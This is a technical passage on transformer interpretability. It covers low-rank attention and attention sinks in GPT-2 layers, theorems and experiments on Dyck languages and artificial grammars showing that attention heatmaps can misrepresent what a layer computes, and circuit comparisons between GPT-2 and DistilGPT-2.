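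In the other experiment, the last nine layers of GPT-2 medium stayed in their original places above new random layers. This model did worse than one trained entirely from scratch. The copied weights seem to have been a worse starting point than random ones, because layers that merely lacked useful information should have done about as well as random layers.

All these experiments copied whole layers, including the feed-forward parts, so they can't show how much of the effect comes from attention. In the 16-layer test, copying only the feed-forward parts gave a loss of 2.85, almost as low as the loss from copying only the attention. Copying both gave 2.80.

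The practical use of the finding is Inheritune, a training recipe that builds a smaller model from the early layers of a larger one.

Sanyal and colleagues trained their own GPT-2 models, including small and XL, from random weights on OpenWebText instead of using OpenAI's. Their results therefore don't conflict with the specific roles that other researchers found for late heads in OpenAI's GPT-2 small, such as completing acronyms.

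### Even attention and a single column

Sanyal and colleagues write that collapsed heads perform "near-uniform averaging" over the text. Without a causal mask, that would be consistent with an attention matrix of rank 1, because if each of 100 tokens gives 1/100 of its attention to every token, including later ones, all the rows are identical.

With the causal mask, attention spread evenly over the available tokens has a rank higher than 1. Only one causal attention matrix has a rank of exactly 1, the one in which every token attends only to the first. The first token can attend only to itself, so the first row has a 1 in the first column and zeros elsewhere. In a matrix of rank 1, every row is a multiple of that row, and since each row sums to one, every row must be identical to it.

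Real heads only need to come close to rank 1, so the question is how close even attention comes. The following calculation is not in the paper. In even causal attention, row i has i weights of 1/i, whose squares add up to 1/i. Over 100 tokens, the total squared size is

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 = 5.19

Hardy's inequality limits the size of the largest component. Multiplying this matrix by a list of numbers gives their running averages: the first number, the mean of the first two, the mean of the first three, and so on. The inequality states that the squares of the running averages add up to at most four times the sum of the squares of the original numbers. The largest squared singular value is the greatest factor by which a matrix can increase such a sum, so here it can't exceed 4. That is about 77% of 5.19, below the 90% threshold, so a matrix of even attention needs at least two components.

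The largest squared singular value cannot exceed 4 for a list of any length, and its limit for 100 numbers is lower. Dimitrov, Gadjev and colleagues (2020) proved a bound in *Hardy's Inequalities in Finite Dimensional Hilbert Spaces* that puts it at no more than 3.57 for 100 numbers, or 69% of the total. A formula for long lists in *Sharp Hardy's inequalities in Hilbert spaces*, by Dimitrov, Gadjev and Ismail (2024), gives an estimate of 2.75, or 53%. The share was 75% in the five-token example, so evenly spread attention moves further from rank 1 as the text gets longer.

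Two components are not enough either. If A is the even matrix, the entry of AAᵀ in row i and column j is 1 divided by the larger of i and j. The squares of these entries add up to 8.74, which is also the sum of the fourth powers of A's singular values. The fourth powers of the two largest singular values therefore add up to at most 8.74, so their squares add up to at most √(2 × 8.74), or 4.18. This is 81% of the sum of all the squared singular values, so the even matrix for 100 tokens has an approximate rank of at least 3.

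In the last four layers of the retrained GPT-2 small, the heads with the highest rank have an average rank of 1.22. A head with a rank of 3 on some texts and 1 on the rest would have that average if only 11% of the texts gave a rank of 3. The low average therefore suggests an attention sink rather than even attention.

A second measurement in the paper supports this for the larger models. Sanyal and colleagues counted how many columns of a matrix are needed to reach 90% of its squared size. In many deeper layers of GPT-2 medium, large and XL, the average was close to one. The first author's blog post, Sanyal (2024), in *Inheritune*, likewise describes many of the rank-1 matrices as essentially single columns. Here is how both measures come out for three ideal heads over 100 tokens:

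| Where each token attends | Share of the largest component | Approximate rank | Columns needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token only | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| Evenly over all available tokens | At most 69% | At least 3 | 30 |
| 75% to the first token, 25% to the previous one | At least 90% | 1 | 1 |

The argument from the 1.22 figure assumes that the ranks come from causal matrices, but there is some reason to doubt this. The formula for the measured matrix has no mask, and the paper's heatmaps leave the mask out for visual clarity. The ranks of the earlier layers are also surprisingly low. A perfect previous-token head would have an approximate rank of 89 over 100 tokens, but in layers 4–7 of the retrained model, the highest rank in each layer averages 9.48. Even if the highest rank were 1 in three of those layers, it could reach only about 35 in the fourth. OpenAI's GPT-2 small, however,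 has a sharp previous-token head in these layers, head 4.11.

Either the retrained model has no such sharp head in these layers, or the ranks come from matrices without the mask. In the second case, a rank near 1 could also result from even attention. The column counts would still rule out even attention for the larger models, because without a mask it needs 90 of the 100 columns, but the paper gives no column counts for GPT-2 small.

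### What a dominant column can hide

The third head in the table has the same approximate rank as a head that attends only to the first token, even though it gives a quarter of its attention to the previous token at almost every position. The ranks match because the measure uses squared weights. The squares of 0.75 and 0.25 are 0.5625 and 0.0625, so the first column accounts for 90% of the squared size of each row but receives only 75% of the attention.

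If a head spreads the remainder more widely, its matrix can count as rank 1 with even less attention on the first token. When each token divides the remainder evenly over nine others, about half of the attention on the first token is enough. Raising the threshold to 95% helps only a little, because the matrix still counts as rank 1 when each token gives about 19% of its attention to the previous one.

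The remainder may also matter more than its size suggests, because sinks usually have short value vectors. If the sink's value vector is a tenth as long as the others, the previous token contributes over three times as much to the third head's output as the sink does, so most of that output comes from the part of the pattern that the rank measure ignores.

Sanyal and colleagues address this possibility, writing that all tokens other than the sink receive nearly uniform attention and that no meaningful structure remains. If so, "uniform" describes only the attention outside the sink, not the whole matrix. Their evidence is heatmaps, which are poorly suited to the question. The heatmaps for GPT-2 medium average three texts of 40 tokens, which blurs any pattern that depends on the words. They also omit the causal mask, so they include attention to later tokens, which the model never uses, and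 this changes every weight in a row. A more informative test would be to remove the first column from the causal matrices, rescale each row to sum to one, and measure the rank and entropy of what is left.

The paper also proves that a sink weakens the gradient that trains a head's queries and keys. Let ε be the largest share of attention that any token gives to positions other than the sink. The gradient at the head's attention scores is at most 2ε times the gradient at its attention weights. If ε is 0.01, the gradient shrinks by at least 98%, so the queries and keys hardly change and the head tends to stay as it is.

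This could explain why the copied late layers did worse than random ones in GPT-2 medium. Random weights start with fairly even attention and can learn in any direction, while a head with a strong sink can change very little. But the proof starts from an existing sink and does not cover how it forms. The third head in the table has an ε of 0.25, which puts the limit at half of the signal. A head can therefore count as collapsed under the rank measure and still be able to learn.

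Other research also suggests that many attention layers are redundant. He et al. (2026), in *Uncovering the Redundancy in Transformers via a Unified Study of Layer Dropping*, attribute this to sparse attention patterns, token vectors that have become too similar, and small attention outputs. Heads that mostly attend to a sink would likely have sparse patterns and small outputs.

### Rank collapse in theory

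Sanyal and colleagues relate their finding to a theoretical result with a similar name. In *Attention is not all you need*, Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) studied attention-only networks, with no residual stream or feed-forward layers. They proved that the vectors of all tokens rapidly become identical with depth if the weights and the initial differences between tokens are small enough. Their result concerns the network's output, whereas Sanyal and colleagues measured the attention matrices of individual heads.

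The proof tracks how far the token vectors are from being identical. If r is this distance before a layer, then after the layer it is at most

c × r³

where c depends on the layer's weights. With c equal to 1 and r starting at 0.5, the limit is 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two and 0.000000007 after three. Ordinary repeated averaging would shrink the differences by a roughly constant factor per layer. The decline is faster here because similar token vectors produce similar queries, which make the rows of the next attention matrix more alike and its mixing more complete.

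An output can collapse even if none of the attention matrices does. In the five-token example, each matrix of even attention has an approximate rank of 2. But after ten such layers without a residual stream, the last token draws 99.6% of its content from the first token. The other tokens draw a still larger share from it, so all five vectors are almost the same.

If every head in a layer attends only to the first token, the layer's attention matrices have rank 1, but the residual stream can still keep the tokens' vectors distinct.

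According to Dong and colleagues, the residual stream is the main protection against collapse because it provides a path that bypasses every attention layer. Feed-forward layers can slow the collapse, but layer normalisation does not prevent it. When the researchers removed the residual connections from BERT, ALBERT and XLNet, the token vectors quickly became nearly identical. None of these is an ordinary decoder-only model. The GPT-2 models with lazy layers all have residual connections, so the theorem does not predict their low-rank attention matrices.

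Chen, Lin and colleagues use "rank collapse" in another sense, for attention that becomes more even as the text gets longer, which makes the token vectors cluster together. With a causal mask, such attention would have a higher approximate rank than the single-column attention matrices in GPT-2.

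## Models trained on artificial grammars: different attention patterns, same ability

A layer whose attention has no visible structure could still be essential to a model's predictions. This is hard to check on English text, because nobody knows exactly which procedure a model should follow. Researchers write the rules of an artificial language themselves, so they can work out an algorithm that solves the task, predict the attention patterns of a model that followed it, and compare them with those of a trained model.

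### Matching brackets with a stack

A Dyck language consists of correctly nested strings of brackets. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2023) trained small models on a Dyck language with two types of bracket, round and square, and at most four brackets open at once.

The usual algorithm for such strings keeps a stack, a list of the brackets that are still open. An opening bracket goes on top of the stack, and a closing bracket removes the one on top. For the string ( [ ] ), the stack changes like this:

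| Token | ( | [ | ] | ( | ) | ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Stack afterwards** | ( | ( [ | ( | ( ( | ( | empty |

After the fifth token, the next token can open a bracket of either type or close the remaining round bracket, but a closing square bracket would be an error. The bracket at the top of the stack determines which closing bracket is correct.

A two-layer transformer can imitate the stack by first computing the depth of each bracket, which is the number of brackets open at that point, in layer 0. In layer 1, each token attends to the most recent bracket that is still open. At the fifth token, all the weight would go to the first "(", past two completed pairs. If every successful model worked this way, the algorithm would be readable from a heatmap of layer 1.

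### Why other patterns also work

Wen and colleagues prove that a model can solve the task with very different attention patterns. Their main theorem covers a two-layer model under strong assumptions. Layer 0 must give each bracket a vector that depends only on the bracket's type and depth. Layer 1 has a single head and no position information, and the model normalises the head's output to a standard length. The model must also make the best possible predictions on strings of any length.

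The argument adapts an idea from formal language theory, where inserting a repeatable piece into a string shows what a machine must ignore.

1. Take a string that ends in a closing bracket while another bracket is still open. Somewhere before the end, insert the pair "[ ]" many times. The top of the stack at the end is unchanged, so the correct prediction is too.
2. Without position information, every copy of the pair adds the same vector to the head's output before normalisation.
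3. If this vector is not zero, it dominates the output once there are enough copies. After normalisation, the output is then almost the same whichever bracket is still open, and the model can't tell which closing bracket is correct.
4. The contributions of the opening bracket and its closing partner must therefore cancel.

Let q be the closing bracket that attends, o an earlier opening bracket and c its closing partner. If s is the head's score and v a value vector, the contributions cancel when

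exp(s(q, o)) vₒ + exp(s(q, c)) v_c = 0

The value vectors are the same whichever token attends, so the difference s(q, o) − s(q, c) must be the same for every closing bracket q. Wen and colleagues call this the balance condition. It does not constrain the attention of opening brackets, which already determine their matching closing brackets.

The condition leaves most of the scores free to vary. With two bracket types and a maximum depth of four, there are 16 combinations of bracket and depth, and therefore 256 scores. The condition imposes at most 56 constraints on them (eight pairs, each compared across eight closing brackets), so at least 200 can vary freely. One could pick a random score for every opening bracket, and the condition would then constrain only the score of its closing partner.

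Wen and colleagues also prove a converse, that if the vectors from layer 0 are linearly independent and the feed-forward part is large enough, any scores that satisfy the condition can form part of a perfect solution. In such a solution, the value vectors make completed pairs cancel, and the feed-forward part finds the deepest remaining bracket.

For example, suppose that a model has read a start token and then "( [ ]". The value vector of the start token is zero, that of "(" is a, and that of "[" is b. Three heads with different attention can then give the model the same information:

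| Attention at the last token | start | ( | [ | ] | Value of "]" | Head output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack-like | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −b | a |
| Even | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −b | 0.25a |
| Skewed | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | −4b | 0.1a |

After normalisation, all three outputs are the same vector, which indicates that a round bracket is still open. In the skewed head, the already closed square bracket gets four times as much attention as the round bracket that determines the answer. Anyone who read the heatmap without the value vectors would therefore pick the wrong bracket.

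Attention spread evenly over the tokens is enough in both layers. Layer 0 can assign +1 to each opening bracket and −1 to each closing one. Averaging these values over n tokens gives the depth divided by n. The start token's share of the average is 1/n, so dividing the first number by the second gives the depth. Without a start token, heads that average evenly would produce the same output for "(" and "( (", because the average of the tokens is the same.

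In this solution, the layers that attend evenly do all the bracket matching. Their attention matrices would be identical for any text of the same length, so no one could identify the task from their heatmaps.

### Forty training runs

The proof shows that such solutions exist, but training might never produce them. Wen and colleagues therefore trained two-layer models with one head per layer on strings of fewer than 28 brackets. They tested predictions only where the next token was a closing bracket, because only those positions have a single correct answer. All the models reached at least 97% accuracy, but their layer 1 attention was mostly not stack-like.

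To compare two models on the same text, the researchers added up the squared differences between their attention matrices A and A′:

Variation = Σᵢ Σⱼ (Aᵢⱼ − A′ᵢⱼ)²

(The attention variability that Vig and Belinkov measured compares one head across different texts instead.) The averages over 40 random initialisations, for a text of 16 brackets, were:

| Models compared | Average variation |
|---|---|
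| Standard, with position embeddings | 2.20 |
| Standard, without position embeddings | 2.27 |
| Layer 0 replaced by fixed type and depth vectors | 0.24 |
| Random attention matrices | 2.85 |

The standard models differed from one another almost as much as random matrices do (2.20 versus 2.85), but this comparison is less conclusive than it looks because the measure also depends on how concentrated the attention is. If two heads put all their weight on different tokens in a row, that row adds 2 to the sum, so perfectly sharp heads could differ by up to about 30 over the whole text. Random matrices differ by much less because their attention is spread broadly. Between sharp heads, a variation of 2.20 would mean that they disagreed in about one row out of 16. The trained patterns do look different in the heatmaps, but the number alone doesn't establish that.

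When layer 0 supplied only the type and depth of each bracket, the variation fell to about a tenth. The theorem covers this setting, so training can settle on similar patterns even where many others would work. The researchers suggest that the restrictions on the model limited the variation. Using different vectors for type and depth, or a different learning rate, still changed the patterns considerably.

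These models did worse on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, so their accuracy on short strings doesn't show that they had learned a general method for matching brackets. Models that violated the balance condition more tended to have lower accuracy on the long strings. A training penalty that encouraged completed pairs to cancel reduced the violations and improved accuracy on long strings. A measure based on both scores and values was therefore informative about the models' ability, but the models didn't need stack-like attention to succeed.

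### Grammars in which units have no visible end

In a Dyck string, every bracket shows whether it opens or closes something. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) chose context-free grammars whose strings make this much harder to see. A context-free grammar starts from one root symbol and repeatedly replaces each symbol with a short sequence of others until only tokens remain. Their main grammars have seven levels, each rule produces two or three symbols, and the only tokens are 1, 2 and 3. The median string length ranges from 238 to 307 tokens across these grammars.

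One grammar includes these rules:

- 12 → 9 8
- 9 → 3 3
- 8 → 1 2, or 8 → 3 3 1
- 7 → 2 2 1

The symbol 12 can expand to 9 8 and then to 3 3 1 2. But those four tokens could also be an 8 (3 3 1) followed by the first token of a 7, and only later tokens can determine which parse is correct.

Dynamic programming, the standard method for such problems, records which symbols could have produced each stretch of the string and combines neighbouring stretches into longer ones. In the example, 3 3 could come from a 9 and 1 2 from an 8, so the four tokens together could come from a 12. If a model using this method stores the result for each unit at the unit's last token, it has to move information from the second 3 to the final 2. Tokens at the ends of units should therefore attend to the ends of neighbouring units.

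Allen-Zhu and Li trained randomly initialised models with the GPT-2 small architecture on 4.9 billion tokens of freshly generated strings. The hardest of their main grammars probably has more than 10⁸⁰ strings, too many for a model to memorise.

### Subtracting the average for each distance

The raw attention weights depended mainly on the distance between tokens. Some heads concentrated on nearby tokens and others reached much further, and this range also varied between layers. The first-layer heads of GPT-2 small, which was trained on English, also have positional kernels of different widths.

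To see what else affects attention, Allen-Zhu and Li subtracted each head's average weight at each distance:

Bᵢⱼ = Aᵢⱼ − Ā(i − j)

Here Ā(p) is the average weight that the head gives to a token p places back, over all positions in a large sample of strings. Suppose that 3 3 1 2 are the latest tokens in a longer string, and that the final 2 ends a unit. A head's weights might be:

| Attended token | Distance | Weight | Average at this distance | Difference |
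|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (end of the 8) | 0 | 0.30 | 0.31 | −0.01 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.20 | −0.02 |
| 3 (end of the 9) | 2 | 0.16 | 0.10 | +0.06 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.03 | 0.04 | −0.01 |

A heatmap of the attention weights would be brightest at the current and previous tokens, but the end of the preceding unit stands out in the differences in the weights.

The real models showed the same tendency. Tokens at the ends of units received more attention than others at the same distance, and the excess dropped sharply even one token away from the end. It was largest when the attending token was also at the end of a unit. The attending token's exact position mattered less, probably because a model often needs a few more tokens to detect that a unit has ended. The excess was greatest for the nearest units in the grammar and declined for units further away.

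The differences are relative and average to zero at any given distance, so if 40% of tokens end a unit and receive 0.06 more than average, the other 60% must receive 0.04 less. The method can therefore reveal a preference for the ends of units even in a head whose attention depends mostly on distance.

The preference for the nearest units is harder to interpret. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the effects of position and content multiply, and the same may be true here. Suppose a head gives the end of a unit 1.5 times the average weight at every distance. If the average is 0.10 for tokens 3 places back and 0.02 for tokens 15 places back, the end of a unit exceeds the average by 0.05 at the shorter distance and 0.01 at the longer one. The nearest end would stand out most, even though the head has only a general preference for short distances and no additional preference for neighbouring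 units. Dividing by the average instead of subtracting it would help distinguish between these two kinds of preference.

Different layers attended to the ends of units at different levels of the grammar. Allen-Zhu and Li also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a unit's symbol from the model's vectors. The probes could predict these symbols from earlier layers for small units than for large ones.

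### Whether the models need this pattern

On the last layer, the probes could identify most of the units that each token belonged to, although the training data never included this information. They were much less accurate on a model with random weights. The vectors at the end of a unit and at the positions immediately next to it were enough to identify that unit. This fits the idea that the models store intermediate results there for use at later tokens.

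The study also includes two variants whose attention can't respond to the text at all. In the first, the weights depend only on relative position and the model learns them in training. In the second, they are fixed in advance, and eight heads average evenly over the last 1, 3, 7 and so on up to 255 tokens. The prediction error below is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 if the model's probabilities for the next token match those of the grammar exactly:

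| Attention | Error, easiest main grammar | Error, hardest main grammar | Probe accuracy for the largest units, hardest grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GPT-2 | 0.00008 | 0.00455 | 85.9% |
| Content and relative position | 0.00011 | 0.00043 | 93.5% |
| Relative position only | 0.00009 | 0.00093 | 93.9% |
| Fixed, even averages | 0.00004 | 0.00112 | 93.5% |
| Random weights | – | – | 68.6% |

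The model with fixed averages cannot attend specifically to the ends of units, yet its last layer encodes the largest units better than the standard model's does, and its error on the hardest grammar is a quarter as large. Its greater width, 1,024 numbers per token instead of 768, may have helped. Even so, the result shows that a model can learn a difficult grammar with attention that contains no information about it. This supports Wen and colleagues in a more realistic setting than their theorem covers, with 12 layers and ordinary training.

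Attention that responds to the text seems to improve predictions. The fairest comparison is between the two models that use relative position, because they have the same positional information. On the hardest grammar, letting attention also depend on the text cut the error by more than half, from 0.00093 to 0.00043. It didn't improve predictions on the easiest grammar. The standard model probably did badly because it uses absolute positions, which are less convenient for learning rules about relative distance.

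Allen-Zhu and Li regard the attention patterns and the stored information as strong evidence that their models largely mimic dynamic programming. They don't claim to have identified the exact procedure, since dynamic programming can be implemented in exponentially many ways. The evidence is also correlational. A direct test would be to replace each attention weight in a trained model with its head's average for the same distance between tokens, and measure how much worse the predictions became. This would remove the preference for the ends of units.

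The patterns in this study are still better evidence of an algorithm than an arbitrary heatmap, because the grammar predicted which tokens should attend to which. Their absence would not have ruled out the algorithm or shown that the layers were idle, since the model with fixed averages performed well. Allen-Zhu and Li trained each model only once, so it is also unclear how consistently the patterns would recur. Repeated runs matter because, as the Dyck experiments show, one successful model can have a stack-like pattern that another lacks.

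### How far the results apply to English

Allen-Zhu and Li deliberately made their grammars harder than English syntax. For comparison, they derived a grammar from the Penn Treebank, a collection of English sentences with their grammatical structure marked. They used word classes, such as plural nouns, as tokens instead of words, and left out rare rules. The strings averaged only 28 tokens. A two-layer model with about 135,000 parameters generated grammatical strings around 95% of the time, and one with 1.3 million parameters did so 99% of the time. Models this small could not learn the hardest artificial grammar.

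English grammar of this kind therefore seldom requires a model to combine units hundreds of tokens apart. A small model can probably rely on local clues for much of it. For example, an adverb followed by an adjective is enough to show what kind of phrase they form. The patterns that develop on the artificial grammars may be weaker or absent in a model trained on English, even one with the same architecture.

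Modeling English also requires abilities that modeling these grammars doesn't. Allen-Zhu and Li report, without giving figures, that the two variants with position-only attention perform much worse than other GPT models when trained on Wikipedia and books. This makes sense, because a model that attends by position alone can't look up a name or a repeated phrase wherever it occurs. The solution to the Dyck task has a similar limitation, because it cancels every completed pair, while a completed clause in English usually helps predict later words.

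The theorem shows that an attention pattern need not reveal what a layer does, but it can't show how often patterns fail to do so in models trained on English. The attention patterns of the acronym heads in GPT-2 small did indicate their function, and the same types of head appeared in all four training runs of the 3-million-parameter model.

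## GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2: similar attention patterns, different behaviour

In the bracket experiments, models with different attention patterns could solve the same task. Two models can also have similar attention by the usual measures and behave very differently, as GPT-2 small and DistilGPT-2 do. DistilGPT-2 has six layers instead of 12 and 82 million parameters instead of 124 million. Its developers started it from copies of roughly every other GPT-2 layer, then trained it both to predict text and to match GPT-2's predictions. In this method, called knowledge distillation, GPT-2 is the teacher and DistilGPT-2 is the student.

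### Similar averages on short stories

The preprint *What Survives Distillation?* compared the two models on 1,000 texts of 64 to 256 tokens from TinyStories, a collection of simple stories. The average entropy of an attention head was 2.001 bits in GPT-2 and 2.094 bits in DistilGPT-2, equivalent to attention spread evenly over 4.0 and 4.3 tokens. The largest attention weight in a row averaged 0.507 in GPT-2 and 0.493 in DistilGPT-2.

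The researchers then compared individual heads, pairing each student layer with a teacher layer at about the same relative depth. The cosine similarity of the attention matrices averaged 0.894, compared with 0.631 when they paired layers with the same number. Entropy differed by only 0.007 bits on average between the heads matched by depth. The student's slightly higher overall entropy therefore seems to come from the teacher layers it lacks, which must have narrower attention than the others, rather than from broader attention in the layers it has.

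The clearest difference is in layer 1, where attention to the previous token averages about 0.36 in DistilGPT-2 and 0.24 in GPT-2. The preprint suggests that DistilGPT-2 moves local copying into earlier layers. But its layer 1 corresponds to GPT-2's layer 2, which contains head 2.2, one of GPT-2's two sharpest previous-token heads. If DistilGPT-2's layer 1 started as a copy of that layer, it could have inherited some of this attention.

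A cosine similarity of 0.894 is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because attention to the first token can produce much of it. Suppose two heads both give the first token 0.8 of their attention, but one gives the remaining 0.2 to the previous token and the other gives it to a name 20 tokens back. The similarity of the two rows is 0.64/0.68, or 0.94, even though the heads share no attention beyond the first token. The preprint doesn't report the similarity with the first token excluded.

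### How GPT-2 finds the right name

The preprint then reports tests of the models on two tasks that other researchers had already analysed in GPT-2 small. One is indirect object identification, which *Interpretability in the Wild* introduced. The model has to continue sentences such as "After Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that occurs only once.

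That study traced the behaviour to a circuit of 26 attention heads, a part of the network that accounts for most of its performance on the task. For the example sentence, the circuit's main steps are as follows.

1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads 0.1 and 3.0 attend to the first "John". Induction heads 5.5 and 6.9 attend to "went", the token after it, with the help of previous-token heads 2.2 and 4.11. Both groups write into the residual stream that this name has occurred before, and where.
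2. At the final "to", heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 attend to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51, and bring this information to the end of the sentence. The study calls them S-inhibition heads, because they steer later heads away from the subject.
3. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, the name movers, also work at the final "to". Their queries now contain a signal to avoid "John", so most of their attention goes to "Mary" (0.59 on average). They copy the name they attend to, which raises the probability of "Mary".

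The usual measure of success is the logit difference. A logit is the score a model gives a possible next token before a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. GPT-2's average logit for the right name was 3.56 higher than for the subject, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely (e³·⁵⁶ ≈ 35).

In the second step, the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John" and pass on some information about the name, but mostly the position of the first "John", which the heads in the first step had stored there. This makes their attention easy to misread. The researchers showed this by replacing the S-inhibition heads' output with their output on a sentence in which the first two names had changed places. The heads could still attend to the second "John", but the logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model now gave the wrong name the higher logit. When the researchers instead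 kept the positions and replaced the names with random ones, the difference fell only to 2.45.

Head 10.7 attends to the names much as the name movers do, but like head 11.10, it lowers the probability of the name it attends to.

### DistilGPT-2 prefers the wrong name

On 1,000 prompts of this kind, GPT-2 ranked the right name above the wrong one 94.8% of the time, and DistilGPT-2 did so only 35.2% of the time. Guessing between the two names would give 50%, so DistilGPT-2's errors are systematic. Its average logit difference was −0.467, compared with 2.942 for GPT-2.

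GPT-2 scored 99.3% in *Interpretability in the Wild* but 79.7% in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), possibly because the prompts or the scoring differed. DistilGPT-2 does not fail at every task. On a task that involved continuing a sequence of numbers, Haskins and Adams (2025), in *Distilled Circuits*, measured average logit differences of 6.12 for GPT-2 and 3.75 for DistilGPT-2, so DistilGPT-2 still favoured the right number.

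The preprint suggests, but does not test, that the student may favour names that appear more often in the prompt, since the subject occurs twice. Prompts from the earlier study, which add the sentence "Mary had a good day" so that both names occur twice, could help to check this. With that addition, GPT-2 ranks the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time instead of 0.7%. If the student simply favours frequent names, the same addition should make it predict "Mary" more often.

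To check whether any student head performed the function of a name mover, the researchers took five GPT-2 heads and, for each one, looked for the student head with the most similar attention pattern. They also measured how much more each head attends to the correct name than to the subject. The last column below gives this difference for the student head as a percentage of the difference for the GPT-2 head. A negative number means the student head attends more to the subject.

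| GPT-2 head | Closest student head | Correlation of attention | Preference for the right name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.6 | 0.1 | −0.15 | 0% |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.14 | 0% |
| 10.0 | 1.6 | 0.44 | −15% |
| 10.6 | 1.6 | 0.65 | −21% |
| 11.2 | 1.6 | 0.78 | Undefined |

All three positive correlations involve the same student head, 1.6, so they are not three separate signs that naming heads survived. The highest, 0.78, is the least relevant because it involves head 11.2, which is only a backup in GPT-2's circuit. *Interpretability in the Wild* reports that this head attends more to the first mention of the subject than to the right name. It therefore has no preference for the right name that a student head could preserve, which may be why the last value is undefined.

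The search considered only the 20 student components with the largest direct effect on the two names' logits, so it could have missed heads with better-matching attention. But a lower-ranked head could hardly be doing a name mover's job, because name movers work by affecting those logits directly. The largest direct contribution of any layer in the student was 0.0168, compared with 2.74 for layer 9 of GPT-2. The attention patterns suggest that nothing in the student works like GPT-2's name movers, and this difference is better evidence for that conclusion. The researchers acknowledge that the student might still have some other, weaker way of doing the task.

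### Comparing years

DistilGPT-2 does much better on the second task. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) gave GPT-2 prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". The next two digits should form a number above 32. GPT-2 assigns much higher probability to such numbers than to others, with a sharp drop at the starting year.

Attention only locates the starting year, which the feed-forward parts then compare with the possible answers. At the final "17", several heads in layers 5 to 9, including 9.1, attend to the "32" of the starting year. Hanna and colleagues examined which tokens the output of such heads favours and found that it raises the probability of "32" itself, which is a wrong answer. The feed-forward parts of layers 9 to 11 then raise the probabilities of larger numbers.

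The attention pattern would look just as sensible if the model compared the years in the wrong direction. Given prompts of the form "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", GPT-2 still predicted later years, even though the war must have started earlier. Hanna and colleagues found that it used the same circuit as before, with the heads attending to the right year despite the wrong answer.

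On 1,000 prompts, DistilGPT-2 was right 87.3% of the time and GPT-2 94.0%. DistilGPT-2 gave valid years a total probability of 0.750, and GPT-2 gave them 0.855. DistilGPT-2's head 4.1 attends much like GPT-2's head 9.1, with an average correlation of 0.945. The largest direct contributions in DistilGPT-2 come from head 4.1 and the feed-forward parts of layers 4 and 5. In GPT-2 they come from head 9.1 and the feed-forward parts of layers 9 and 10, so the computation seems to be divided similarly in the two models.

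*What Survives Distillation?* calls head 9.1 a comparison head and concludes that the student actively moved the teacher's mechanism into its own layer 4. Both claims go further than the evidence. Head 9.1 supplies the year, but the comparison happens mostly in the feed-forward layers. The move may have required no learning, because one of the preprint's lists of matching layers pairs the student's layer 4 with GPT-2's layer 9. If layer 4 started as a copy of layer 9, head 4.1 started as a copy of head 9.1 and may have kept its pattern. Comparing head 4.1 before and after training would show whether it did.

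The correlation of 0.945 also says less about the year than it seems to. The preprint lists the weight on the starting year for five prompts:

| Starting year | GPT-2 head 9.1 | DistilGPT-2 head 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1102 | 0.099 | 0.156 |
| 1503 | 0.239 | 0.175 |
| 1804 | 0.870 | 0.871 |
| 1505 | 0.085 | 0.233 |
| 1006 | 0.082 | 0.091 |

In three of the five, GPT-2's head gives the year less than 10% of its attention. Most of the rest may go to the first token, which would keep the correlation high however much the year's weight changed. Suppose the prompt with 1505 has 13 tokens, and the first gets 0.80 of the attention in GPT-2 and 0.65 in the student. If the 11 tokens besides the first and the year share what is left evenly, the two rows have a correlation of 0.97, even though the student gives the year nearly three times as much weight.

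The researchers tentatively explain the different outcomes by suggesting that a circuit survives if its essential steps fit into the student's six layers. This is plausible, but both circuits rely on late layers in GPT-2, so their location there doesn't explain why only one survived. The number of sequential steps might explain it. To compare years, an attention head retrieves one number, and the feed-forward layers do the remaining computation. Finding the name takes at least three attention steps in a row, each using the result of the one before. Even so, the student had enough layers for those three steps but didn't develop the circuit.

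Two tasks and one pair of models are too few to decide between such explanations. The preprint is also inconsistent in places: it matches the student's layers 3 and 4 with GPT-2's layers 7 and 9 in one list and with layers 6 and 8 in another. It says that 19 of the 24 heads in the naming circuit have no counterpart in the student, which leaves five, but then analyses seven that do. These inconsistencies make the comparisons of matched heads less certain but don't affect the accuracy figures.

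### Weight and contribution

An attention pattern can differ from a head's effect for two reasons. One lies inside the head. At token i, the head's output is

Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)

where xⱼ is the input vector at token j, and f(xⱼ) is what the value and output matrices turn it into. If a head gives a weight of 0.9 to a token whose transformed vector has length 0.1, that token contributes a vector of length 0.09. A second token with a weight of 0.1 and a vector of length 5 contributes 0.5, more than five times as much. If the two vectors point the same way, 85% of the output comes from the token that looks negligible in the heatmap.

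Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the length of the weighted vector, ‖Aᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)‖, instead of the weight alone. They tested this on 992 Wikipedia texts with BERT, an encoder model. BERT's separator token, full stops and commas receive a lot of attention, but their contributions were small. For the separator, weight and vector length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so the heads that attended to it most tended to take the shortest vectors from it. Decoder models likewise attend heavily to the first token but take only short vectors from it.

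The correction matters less for ordinary words. Their weight and vector length were almost uncorrelated (−0.06), and over all tokens the length within a head typically varied by about 22% around its average. A plot of weights is therefore usually a fair guide to which ordinary words contribute most, but a poor one for tokens that receive a lot of attention and contribute little. In one BERT head, however, the longest vector was 13 times as long as the shortest. Common words also tended to have short vectors without receiving less attention, so the model seems to reduce their contribution in a way that a plot of weights doesn't show.

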